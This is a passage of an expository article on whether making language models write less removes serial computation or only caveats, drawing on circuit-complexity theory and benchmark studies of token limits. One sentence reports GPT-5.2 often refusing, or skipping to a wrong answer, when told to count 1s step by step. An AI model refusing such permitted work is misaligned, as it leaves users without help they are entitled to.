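# Does Shortening a Language Model's Output Remove Computation or Only Caveats?

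## What is removed when a model is made to write less?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who run these models have good reasons to want shorter output, because every extra word takes time, money and energy, and readers tire of padding. But models that must answer briefly often make more mistakes. The lost-computation explanation is that a model does part of its computation in the text it writes, so shortening the text removes some of that computation. The dropped-caveat explanation is that the model can work out as much as before and leaves out only the caveats (hedges, corrections, warnings and admissions of ignorance) that would have kept its answer from counting as wrong.

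### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists up through a fixed stack of layers. The model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 of them. In each layer every position in the text first draws on information from other positions, an operation known as attention, and the network then transforms each position separately. At the top of the stack the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. This single run, which yields one new token, is a forward pass. The program then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve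 Inherently Serial Problems*, where TF stands for the whole network,

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1, \dots, x_n), \qquad x_{n+2} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1, \dots, x_n, x_{n+1}).$$

Results move only from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 30 works out a number, layer 5 cannot use it, in that pass or in any later one, unless the model writes it out as a token. The number then enters at the first layer, and every layer can use it in the next step. The model can therefore do far more serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, across many forward passes than within one, where the limit is low, as Li and colleagues prove.

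A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Older models write it in the reply the user reads, often because the prompt tells them to think step by step. Reasoning models write most of it as hidden reasoning, followed by a visible answer. The hidden reasoning can be much longer than the answer. In a sample usage record from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the user pays for but does not see. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought from its Claude models either, and customers can get at most a summary written by a different model.

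### What each way of shortening cuts

"Shortening" covers several interventions that remove different things. An instruction to be brief doesn't specify what to cut. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts that ask for shorter replies. On a set of mathematics questions, "Be concise" reduced the average reply from GPT-4o, a model without hidden reasoning, from 586 tokens to 415, and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. The working and the explanation were in the same visible text, so the token count doesn't show which of them shrank. *SEER* (2025) reports that such prompts shorten the reasoning of most models, but by small and inconsistent amounts, and in some cases without any loss of accuracy. In a reasoning model, a request for brevity may trim only the visible answer, but some wordings also reduce the hidden reasoning. Anthropic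 tells developers that "Answer directly without deliberating" suppresses Claude's thinking.

A hard token limit cuts whatever comes last. OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits count hidden reasoning and visible answer together, and OpenAI warns that a reply can hit the limit before any visible text appears. The model may therefore have worked out an answer that it never delivers. *APR* (2026), a study of redundant reasoning, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It found the correct answer inside 23.2% of the responses that ran out of tokens, all of which would have scored zero. Budget forcing, used in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a gentler variant. When the reasoning reaches a set length, the program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model must answer from what it has. This cuts off the end of the reasoning but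 not the answer.

A length penalty acts earlier, in training, by lowering the model's reward as it writes more tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the penalty on a response is

$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}.$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, C_max is a cap on the deduction, and b is the reasoning effort that the prompt requests, from 1 to 100. The constant k₀ sets the overall strength of the penalty, b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, and each drop of τ points in b multiplies the penalty per token by about 2.7. Only reasoning tokens count towards ℓ, so the penalty does not directly apply to the visible answer. A model trained under such a penalty can learn which tokens it can do without, which a sudden cut-off does not allow. *Just Enough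 Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalized extra tokens most on the problems a small model usually solved, and halved the model's average token use with no significant drop in performance.

Users encounter this kind of training through the reasoning effort setting. Customers of the DeepSeek model choose among three levels, which correspond to b = 100, 75 and 50. Lower settings remove different things in different products. Anthropic's *Effort* says that the setting generally affects all tokens, including the visible reply, but the notes on particular models are narrower. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort "barely changes how long the model's replies are", so if accuracy falls at low effort on that model, a shorter reply is unlikely to be the reason. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI offers separate controls for the amount of reasoning and the detail of the answer ("verbosity"), so an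 experimenter can cut either one while holding the other roughly constant.

The most drastic way to shorten output is to ban all working. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to give only the final answer, it wrote 10 tokens on average and got 42% right. A reasoning model can obey the same instruction in its visible reply while still reasoning out of sight. A true ban therefore requires a setting that turns reasoning off, which several of the strongest models no longer have. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request to turn it off, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" effort level for GPT-6 Astra. Telling a model to skip its reasoning can also make its output longer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to a small Llama-Nemotron model. It wrote about 80% more tokens than before, and its average accuracy fell from 64.3% to 32.8%. A loss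 of accuracy can be attributed to brevity only if the output did get shorter.

At the other extreme, a prompt can restrict only caveats. One sample prompt in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, meant for users who want fewer interruptions, forbids "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers" and approval steps over hypothetical risks, but includes no instruction to reduce working.

### Two small examples

Suppose a user asks for (17 × 24 − 139) × 3. A model that shows its working writes 408, then 269, then 807. Each step takes one operation because the previous result is already in the text. If the model must answer immediately, it has to do all three operations in the forward pass that begins the answer. A strong current model may well manage this, but a long enough chain of dependent steps will need more sequential computation than the model's layers can do in one pass, unless the problem allows a shortcut. Adding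 a caveat would not improve the score, because "roughly 800, but please check" is still wrong.

Suppose a user asks in what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and wants five words at most. "Einstein won it in 1921" fits the limit but is misleading, because he received the 1921 prize chiefly for his work on the photoelectric effect. With more room, the same model might have given the year and then corrected the premise. That correction requires very little serial computation, since the model only has to retrieve one fact and detect that it conflicts with the question. The Phare benchmark, which tests how often models make things up, gives models questions with false premises and instructions to be brief.

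### What the two explanations predict

| | Lost computation | Dropped caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that suffer | Problems with several dependent steps | False premises, and facts the model lacks |
| Abstentions (declining to give a specific answer) | No fall; wrong answers replace right ones | A fall; wrong answers replace refusals and corrections |
| Filler tokens (dots, counting) before a short answer | Repair at most part of the loss | Repair nothing |
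| Hidden reasoning restored, answer still short | Repairs the loss | Leaves the loss in place |

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, cannot replace written working, because they cannot carry an intermediate result such as 408 back to the network's first layer. They do give the network extra positions for computing in parallel, so they could help if shortening the text had removed that parallel computation. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy depended mostly on the length of the working and hardly at all on its style. They expected blank space to do worse than real working, but did not test it.

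Restoring hidden reasoning separates the two explanations less cleanly than it appears in the table. While reasoning, a model may detect a false premise it would otherwise have missed, then use its few visible words to decline to answer. Restoring the reasoning would then improve performance on a task where the dropped-caveat explanation predicts no improvement. Both explanations can hold for a single question if detecting the problem takes several steps and reporting it takes one sentence.

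Dropping caveats can lower a test score only if the grader gives credit for a correction or an abstention, or at least penalizes a confident error more than no answer. GPT-4o's mathematics score fell from 81% to 42% under a grader that checked only the final number, so dropped caveats cannot explain that fall.

### Why the order of the tokens matters

The structure of a transformer allows a stricter argument, one that needs no experiment. In the attention step, the output at position i is

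$$h'_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where v_j is the information on offer at position j, s_ij is the weight that position i gives to it, and W_O is a fixed matrix. The sum stops at i. A token can influence the tokens after it and none of those before it. So a caveat that follows the answer cannot have helped to compute the answer, and deleting it destroys no computation on which the answer relied. If "807" comes first and the working second, the working is commentary. A caveat that precedes the answer is different, since it becomes part of the input. A reply that opens by saying the prize was not for relativity makes a misleading year less likely to follow.

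For everyday factual questions, most of the text seems to come after the answer. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the contents of 500 replies by ten models, all now old. On average, the bare answer made up about 42% of the text, additional information 21%, irrelevant material 18%, explanations 11.5% and conversational phrases 5%. The answer came at the beginning of about 81% of the replies, so trimming what followed could not have made those answers worse. In most of the other replies, the model had opened with pleasantries. The study has no category for caveats, so it doesn't show how much of the trimmed text would have been qualification.

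The argument has limits. Text after a first answer can still change the final one if the model checks its arithmetic and corrects a mistake. In a reasoning model, all the hidden reasoning comes before the answer, so a caveat at the end of the visible reply may describe something the model had already worked out and used. An instruction to be brief also comes before the whole reply, so it can change the answer directly, regardless of what happens to the text after the answer.

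### Repetition, and a different choice of answer

Some of the missing text may have been redundant, neither working nor caveat. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct chains of thought from four reasoning models, cut each one after its first step, its second and so on, and forced the model to answer at every cut. They counted every step after the earliest cut that gave the right answer as redundant. By that measure, 61% to 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and the test. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step was enough for at least half of the chains. They attribute this redundancy to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length, which gives a model no benefit from stopping sooner.

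These figures probably overstate how much one could safely cut. The procedure always keeps at least one step, so it cannot distinguish problems that needed one step from problems that needed none. It also examines only chains that ended in a correct answer, and the earliest correct answer may be a lucky one that the model would have abandoned a step later. Zhai and colleagues say they measure whether the model still needs a step to reach its answer, not whether the step was useless when the model generated it. Min and colleagues report a lower figure, finding that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens across five models came after the model had reached its final answer.

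Whether a model stays accurate when it writes less seems to depend on which part of its reasoning is cut. Min and colleagues stopped one Qwen model's reasoning when its steps began to repeat and the answer had settled. This saved 28% of the tokens, and accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 81.7% for the full reasoning. A prompt that set a word budget saved 55% of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 54.3%. The comparison is not fair, because the word budget cut about twice as much, but the drop in accuracy shows that it removed more than repetition.

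The remaining possibility is that the instruction changes which answer the model selects. In the Einstein example, the five-word limit did not force the error, because "1921, but not for relativity" also fits. A model that replies "Einstein won it in 1921" has left out a correction it had room for, perhaps because it treats a request for five words as a request for a bare fact. The change goes beyond omission if the model accepts a question that it would have rejected in a longer reply.

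In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) selected 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems because large models did worse on them than small ones. When he asked large models for brief replies to these problems, their accuracy rose by 26 points. He concludes that large models make errors because they elaborate. That would be hard to reconcile with either explanation, since neither predicts that less text will produce better answers. But on questions selected for a model's failures, almost any change of prompt will tend to correct some wrong answers, and Hakim did not compare the request for brevity with a change of wording that left the length alone.

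## What can a transformer compute without writing intermediate steps?

The lost-computation explanation depends on the claim that some problems take more serial computation than a transformer can do in one forward pass. Theorists can examine that claim without running a model. A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten tokens long or ten thousand, so they ask which problems a network of fixed depth can solve at every input length, and how that changes if the network can write tokens before answering. Their main tool is circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them.

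### Circuits and depth

A Boolean circuit consists of gates joined by wires that never loop back. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallelism.

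Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem in general takes a family of circuits, one for every input length n. Complexity theory classifies these families by how their size and depth grow with n. The three circuit classes in the table (AC0, TC0 and NC1) all limit the number of gates to a polynomial in n, so it grows no faster than some fixed power such as n³. L and P are classes of ordinary step-by-step programs.

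| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Parity: is the number of 1s even? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula |
| L | Working memory proportional to log n | Finding whether a path joins two points in an undirected network |
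| P | Running time polynomial in n | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Most complexity theorists believe that all five differ, but the only proved separation is between AC0 and the rest, since no AC0 circuit family can compute a majority. Nobody has yet ruled out that TC0 equals P (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

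### Why a fixed number of layers stays within TC0

A transformer layer only multiplies numbers, compares them, and averages them over positions in the text. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can do each of these, including the sum over n positions that attention requires. We can therefore simulate a layer by replacing each operation with such a circuit. If one layer takes depth c, then 40 layers take depth 40c, which does not depend on n, so the whole forward pass is in TC0.

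The proof depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the entire input and the argument would fail. Proofs usually assume that precision grows as log n bits, just enough to tell n positions apart and to average over all of them. Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit for transformers whose precision stays constant as the input grows. These stay within AC0, so they cannot even decide parity on long enough inputs. Li and colleagues also point out that real hardware rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions and the standard proof no longer works. They repair the proof for fixed-point numbers.

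TC0 is a fairly large class in practical terms, and includes multiplying two long numbers and finding the median of a list. A single forward pass can in principle do a large amount of computation, provided the computation splits into parts that can run in parallel.

### What each written token adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let a transformer write t(n) tokens before it answers, and compared it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their main result is

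$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets that a Turing machine can solve within the stated time and memory, up to a constant factor. The left-hand inclusion means that a transformer can do in t tokens whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. The right-hand inclusion limits how much the written steps can help. There is also a limit on time: a Turing machine can solve any problem in CoT(t(n)) in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

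If the number of written steps grows only as log n, which is about 20 for an input of a million tokens, the memory bound is also proportional to log n, so the model stays within L. Li and colleagues tighten this to TC0, the same class as for no steps at all. If a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and return the answer from the only chain in which every token is the one the model would have written. With log n tokens, the number of chains is still polynomial, so the circuit stays within its size limit and its depth stays constant. In theory, then, a model whose word limit stays fixed as problems grow is still limited to TC0, as it is with no written steps.

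With a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input length n, a transformer can recognize every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, reads one symbol at a time, and updates its state after each. The transformer can imitate it by writing the current state after every symbol. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. That number can still be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running so many forward passes of a large model is probably impractical.

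The results showing what a transformer can compute assume a slightly idealized version of it. Attention divides its weight equally among only the highest-scoring positions, it excludes the current position, and each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input. The upper limits on what a transformer can compute hold with or without these changes.

Li and colleagues give a more concrete construction, in which a constant-depth transformer runs any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. The construction numbers the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it. Each position's encoding stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. At every step, attention fetches the values of those inputs, the rest of the network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token. To compute "x₂ and not x₁" for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 (the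 value of "not x₁") and then 1 (the value of the whole expression). Since each written value re-enters at the first layer, T tokens allow a chain of up to about T dependent operations, even if the network has few layers.

This construction limits what one can conclude from the theorem. The position encodings hold the circuit itself, so the model may be different for every input length. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. In addition, the model spends a token on every gate, including gates that could have run in parallel. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that a model that passes its internal state forward without turning it into words needs only as many rounds as the circuit has layers.

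### Five objects, with and without written steps

Five objects, A to E, are in a row, and a series of instructions rearranges them. The instruction 2 3 1 4 5, for example, moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the object in place 3 to place 2, and the object in place 1 to place 3, and leaves the last two where they are. The task is to work out which object is in place 1 at the end.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
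|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 2 1 4 3 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 2 5 4 1 | E B A D C |

The answer here is E. A model that writes down every arrangement can work out each row from only the row before it and one instruction, so row 4,000 is no harder than row 4.

A model that must answer at once has only the instructions to work from. It could apply one instruction per layer, but merging neighbouring instructions is faster. The first two combine into 2 3 4 5 1 and the last two into 4 1 5 3 2, and the network can work out both in parallel. Merging those results gives 5 2 1 4 3, which turns A B C D E into E B A D C. Four instructions need two rounds of merging, 1,024 need ten, and a million need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly as instructions are added, while the number of layers stays fixed.

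Many problems have a shortcut that avoids this growth. If the only instruction were "move everyone one place to the left", the model would only need to count the instructions, and majority gates can count in constant depth. Counting is not enough in the example because the order of the instructions matters. Exchanging the first two gives B D A E C after two steps instead of B C D E A.

Order can matter with three or four objects too, but the problem then breaks down into a few stages that each amount to counting, so it stays in TC0. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this fails. In the 1980s, David Barrington showed that tracking five objects is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, by turning logic gates into rearrangements. For example, four instructions can compute "x and y": do a, do b, undo a, undo b, where a and b are rearrangements whose order matters. Someone follows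 the instructions for a only if x is true, and those for b only if y is true. If x is false, only b and its undoing remain, so nothing changes overall. The same holds if y is false. If both are true, the objects end up in a new arrangement.

To evaluate a longer formula, we nest these sequences, using the result of one as the a or b of another. With four or fewer objects, the nested sequences have no effect after at most three levels, whatever the inputs. With five, we can choose a and b so that the combined result again cycles all five objects, so the nesting can continue indefinitely. Each level makes the sequence about four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. Therefore, if constant-depth circuits with majority gates could track five objects, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

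Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements non-solvable when such nesting never dies out. The smallest example is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) describes tracking sequences from A5 as a minimal benchmark for hard state tracking, and all four instructions in the table belong to A5. The difficulty probably extends beyond a few unusual sequences. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) assumes that every constant-depth circuit family fails on some input at every sufficiently large length, and derives from this an upper limit on the average accuracy of any such circuit.

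Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Without written steps, accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the problem well, even with few layers. Li and colleagues also tested whether written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from. They trained some models to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not let them read those arrangements back as input. These models still failed, which suggests that the improvement came from the written tokens themselves.

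### How many steps a problem needs

A problem outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than log n. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so the required chain could be just over 20 tokens long or a million. Theorists study more restricted models of a transformer to get tighter bounds.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head draws only on the position with the highest score. It proves, without relying on unproved assumptions, that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for parity, the middle digit of a product and the median of a list. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed network, the chain must grow as the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

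The proof fixes part of the input so that the attention heads attend to the fixed positions and most of the remaining input has no influence. If the chain is short, fixing a few more positions determines every token in it, including the answer, even though other input bits can still vary. A short chain therefore cannot compute parity, because flipping any single bit changes the correct answer.

Amiri and colleagues also measured how much of a chain can be left out. They trained transformers to decide parity by writing the running parity after each bit, and then kept only every k-th step. On inputs of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded as long as k was no more than about 3. When the task was to find the median, leaving out every other step already caused some failures. The layers can compute a few steps between written tokens, so a chain may shrink by a constant factor, but the bounds rule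 out a factor that keeps growing as problems get longer.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much information can pass from earlier text to later text at each step. Under this limit, three problems need chains whose length is proportional to the input's: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers in a list that combine with its last number to give a multiple of m, and finding a path in a network. Following a trail of references through a list needs only as many tokens as the trail has links, however long the list is. The minimum chain length therefore depends on the problem's structure as well as its size.

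They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instances of the three harder problems, with sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the instances grew. At every other reasoning setting, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with the size. They also kept hidden reasoning off and told the model to work in the visible text within a word limit. On the list and network problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words gave near-perfect accuracy even at size 101. They take this as a sign that the model's hidden reasoning was much longer than necessary. That fits the high share of redundant steps that Zhai and colleagues found, and it is compatible with a lower bound that grows with the problem, because a model can write far more than the minimum.

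The two sets of bounds differ on which problems are hard. Parity needs a long chain of thought if each head can use only one position, but it needs none in the model of Tomlinson and colleagues. Majority needs a long chain in their model, although a single gate computes it in TC0. Each theorem describes an idealization that no real transformer matches exactly. GPT-5.2's failure on majority without reasoning suggests that TC0 overestimates what a trained model can do in one pass.

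### How far the argument reaches

The theorems about TC0 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to a given length, a network with enough layers needs no written steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on inputs of n symbols, using the kind of merging that worked for the five objects. That comes to 29 layers for 64 instructions, 37 for 256 and 77 for 262,144. In theory, a 40-layer model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could track five objects through 256 rearrangements without writing any steps.

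Training can find such solutions, at least when the task is the only thing the network learns. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences and recorded the longest stretch over which the best model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the theoretical figure of 4. Each doubling of the network's width added only about seven instructions.

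So the theory doesn't imply that a large model must write out the three steps of (17 × 24 − 139) × 3. If accuracy falls on such a short problem when the steps are omitted, the model probably never learned to do them without writing them out, and more training could fix this without adding tokens to the output.

The five-object result also depends on TC0 and NC1 being different classes, which nobody has proved. *Looped Transformers*, a survey from November 2026, still lists it as a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers, but proving it does not separate TC0 from NC1. If the two classes were equal, constant-depth circuits could track five objects, and the best-known example of a problem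 that requires written steps would no longer be one. The bounds of Amiri and colleagues would still hold because they don't rely on the classes being different, but they apply only to a restricted kind of attention.

There is a larger gap between what a transformer can express and what it learns. Parity is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle compute it without intermediate steps, yet trained transformers consistently fail on long strings unless they write steps. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to the input that would change the answer. For parity, changing any bit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin had earlier shown that a transformer can represent such functions only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds, and that writing steps greatly relaxes this requirement. Shortening the output can therefore remove needed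 computation even on problems well inside TC0.

Learning also limits what written steps can achieve. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from short chains of thought. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking position, such a model is guaranteed to continue correctly on much longer chains only for problems in TC0. Written steps do add the power that Merrill and Sabharwal and Li and colleagues established, but a model may not learn to use it in a way that works at every length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) similarly reports that transformers trained on the five-object problem learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length.

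The format of the intermediate steps also affects accuracy. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on five-object sequences of up to 30 steps and tested them on longer ones. When each step carried its own index marker, the models kept working up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording what had changed at each step helped further. Numbering the steps in a prompt also generally improved the accuracy of three existing models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, especially on longer sequences. In these tests the numbers helped the models find their place, though someone told to cut padding would probably delete them first.

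A model can also skip intermediate steps that it is allowed to write. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2, with hidden reasoning off, to count the 1s in a string one at a time, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total.

The theorems concern work that grows with the length of the input, so they don't apply to recalling a single fact, such as the year of Einstein's prize, which involves no growing chain of dependent steps. They also don't cover hedging, because Li and colleagues use a definition in which each input has exactly one correct output, leaving no place for a caveat or an abstention. We therefore can't use the theory to determine whether a wrong five-word answer about Einstein lacks a computation or a correction. But the theory implies that any loss caused by missing serial computation should grow with the number of dependent steps. If brevity hurts a model's performance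 as much on one-step questions as on forty-step ones, a shortage of serial steps is not the reason.

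## How does accuracy on reasoning problems change as the working gets shorter?

If shortening the output removes computation, accuracy should fall most on problems with many dependent steps. Mathematics benchmarks that grade only the final answer are a good test of this, because dropping caveats cannot lower the score.

### A mathematics competition under token limits

In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They then tested it on problems from a mathematics competition at Northern Kentucky University, with no token limit and under five different limits, and used DeepSeek-R1 to judge the answers.

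| Token limit | Mean length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 69.4% |
| 400 | 120 | 61.9% |
| 320 | 97 | 60.6% |
| 180 | 56 | 51.1% |
| 135 | 42 | 43.4% |
| 100 | 31 | 41.9% |

Accuracy fell most in the two-person speed round, which consists of multi-step numerical problems. It dropped from 57.4% at 400 tokens to 22.9% at 100, while the other two rounds saw drops of about 15 and 19 points. Baral and colleagues think the speed round had the largest drop because its problems require the model to carry intermediate numbers, as the lost-computation explanation predicts.

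The paper calls the limits "maximum token budgets" but does not state whether the program cut replies off, the prompt asked for shorter ones, or both. The scores suggest that the prompt at least stated the limit. The model normally wrote 220 words, so it would rarely have reached an answer if the program had only cut it off after 31, yet it got 42% right. The mean length was also close to 30 words per 100 tokens allowed at every limit. The model seems to have used a constant share of its allowance, and some replies may have reached the limit before the answer.

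The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because it covers 651 problems, while the limited runs leave out problems without a verified answer and cover about 600. This difference does not affect the 20-point fall between 400 and 100 tokens. Of 197 wrong answers that Baral and colleagues examined, about 40% were failures of format or rounding, many with correct mathematics behind them. They do not break these errors down by limit, so shorter replies may have produced more of them. But formatting errors alone would not obviously make accuracy fall twice as much in the speed round as in the others.

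The model had also learned from long solutions, and a model trained to work briefly might have lost less accuracy. But the test included problems from the same years as the training data. A model can repeat a memorized answer without any working, so this overlap would tend to hide the accuracy lost to a length limit.

### How many tokens a problem needs

A gradual decline across a benchmark can hide abrupt changes on individual questions. Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity" for a given model, meaning a minimum reply length below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. If τ_i is that minimum for question i, and every reply has length t, then accuracy on a benchmark of n questions is

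$$A(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\tau_i \le t\},$$

which is the share of questions whose minimum is no greater than t. The curve slopes gently if the minimums are spread out, even though each question switches from wrong to right at a single point.

With 29 of 31 prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got one competition problem right if its response was longer than about 53 tokens and wrong if it was shorter. Across five models and three benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found that the best length threshold for each question correctly classified about 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong. This is weaker evidence for an effect of length than it seems, because they chose each threshold using the same answers they tested it on. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also fits some threshold perfectly, even if length has no effect.

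On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 81% with 586 tokens of working. It scored 79% with 222 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. These instructions leave little room for hedges, pleasantries or explanation, yet accuracy fell by only two points. It fell another 37 points when GPT-4o had to give only the answer. Most of the text could therefore be removed with little loss of accuracy, but removing the rest caused a large drop.

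Models differ in how much of their working they can omit without losing accuracy. With the numbers-only prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B still wrote 304 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 63%. Prompts also shorten answers without regard to how much working each question needs. Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could reach its best accuracy on a set of competition problems with an average of 172 tokens if it wrote only as much as each question required. It normally used 635, and "Be concise" reduced that only to 505.

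*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six recent reasoning models under budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and with practically no limit. Accuracy fell substantially as the budget tightened. When unrestricted, the models' average output ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the models that wrote less tended to lose less accuracy under tighter budgets. Unrestricted output length predicted this loss better than unrestricted accuracy did. Truncation may explain part of this pattern, because a model that needs more tokens to reach its answer is more likely to be cut off before giving it.

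*Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) reports an apparent exception. With budget forcing limiting its reasoning to 256 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model kept at least 95% of its normal accuracy on both school arithmetic and competition mathematics. But the limit applied only to the hidden reasoning. The model could write up to 10,000 tokens in total, so it had room to finish the working in its visible answer. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's inference that the first 256 tokens effectively determine the answer. The competition result is also imprecise. With 200 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the budget the model needed ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

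Oladri and colleagues found no token budget that was sufficient for problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder contest. Without a cap on reasoning, the model finished its reasoning on 56.5% of these problems, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. On the rest, it was still reasoning at the 10,000-token ceiling and got 11.5% right. Hard problems can take thousands of tokens, but a long chain of thought may also mean the model is stuck.

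### Questions that a model solves only sometimes

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected many answers to each mathematics question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then sorted the questions by how often the model was right. On questions it solved more than 25% but at most 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when the reply was about as long as a typical correct one, and lower when it was much shorter or much longer. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. The lower accuracy of much longer replies does not fit token complexity, which implies that extra text can never hurt.

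If that is right, how much accuracy a model loses by writing less depends on how hard the test is for that model. It will lose little on a benchmark that it can already solve almost completely or on one that is far too hard for it. The hardest problems may therefore not gain the most from extra tokens, since a model may be unable to solve them at any length it would normally write.

However, the peak is weaker evidence than it looks. He and colleagues did not control the length of the replies, so a reply may be long because the model had already made a mistake. They also measured each reply's length relative to the average length of correct replies to the same question. This centres the correct replies on zero, so if wrong replies vary more in length, accuracy will peak near zero even if length has no effect. Accuracy also has little room to vary on questions that a model almost always or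 almost never solves.

They also changed length directly through training. The reward was

$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}},$$

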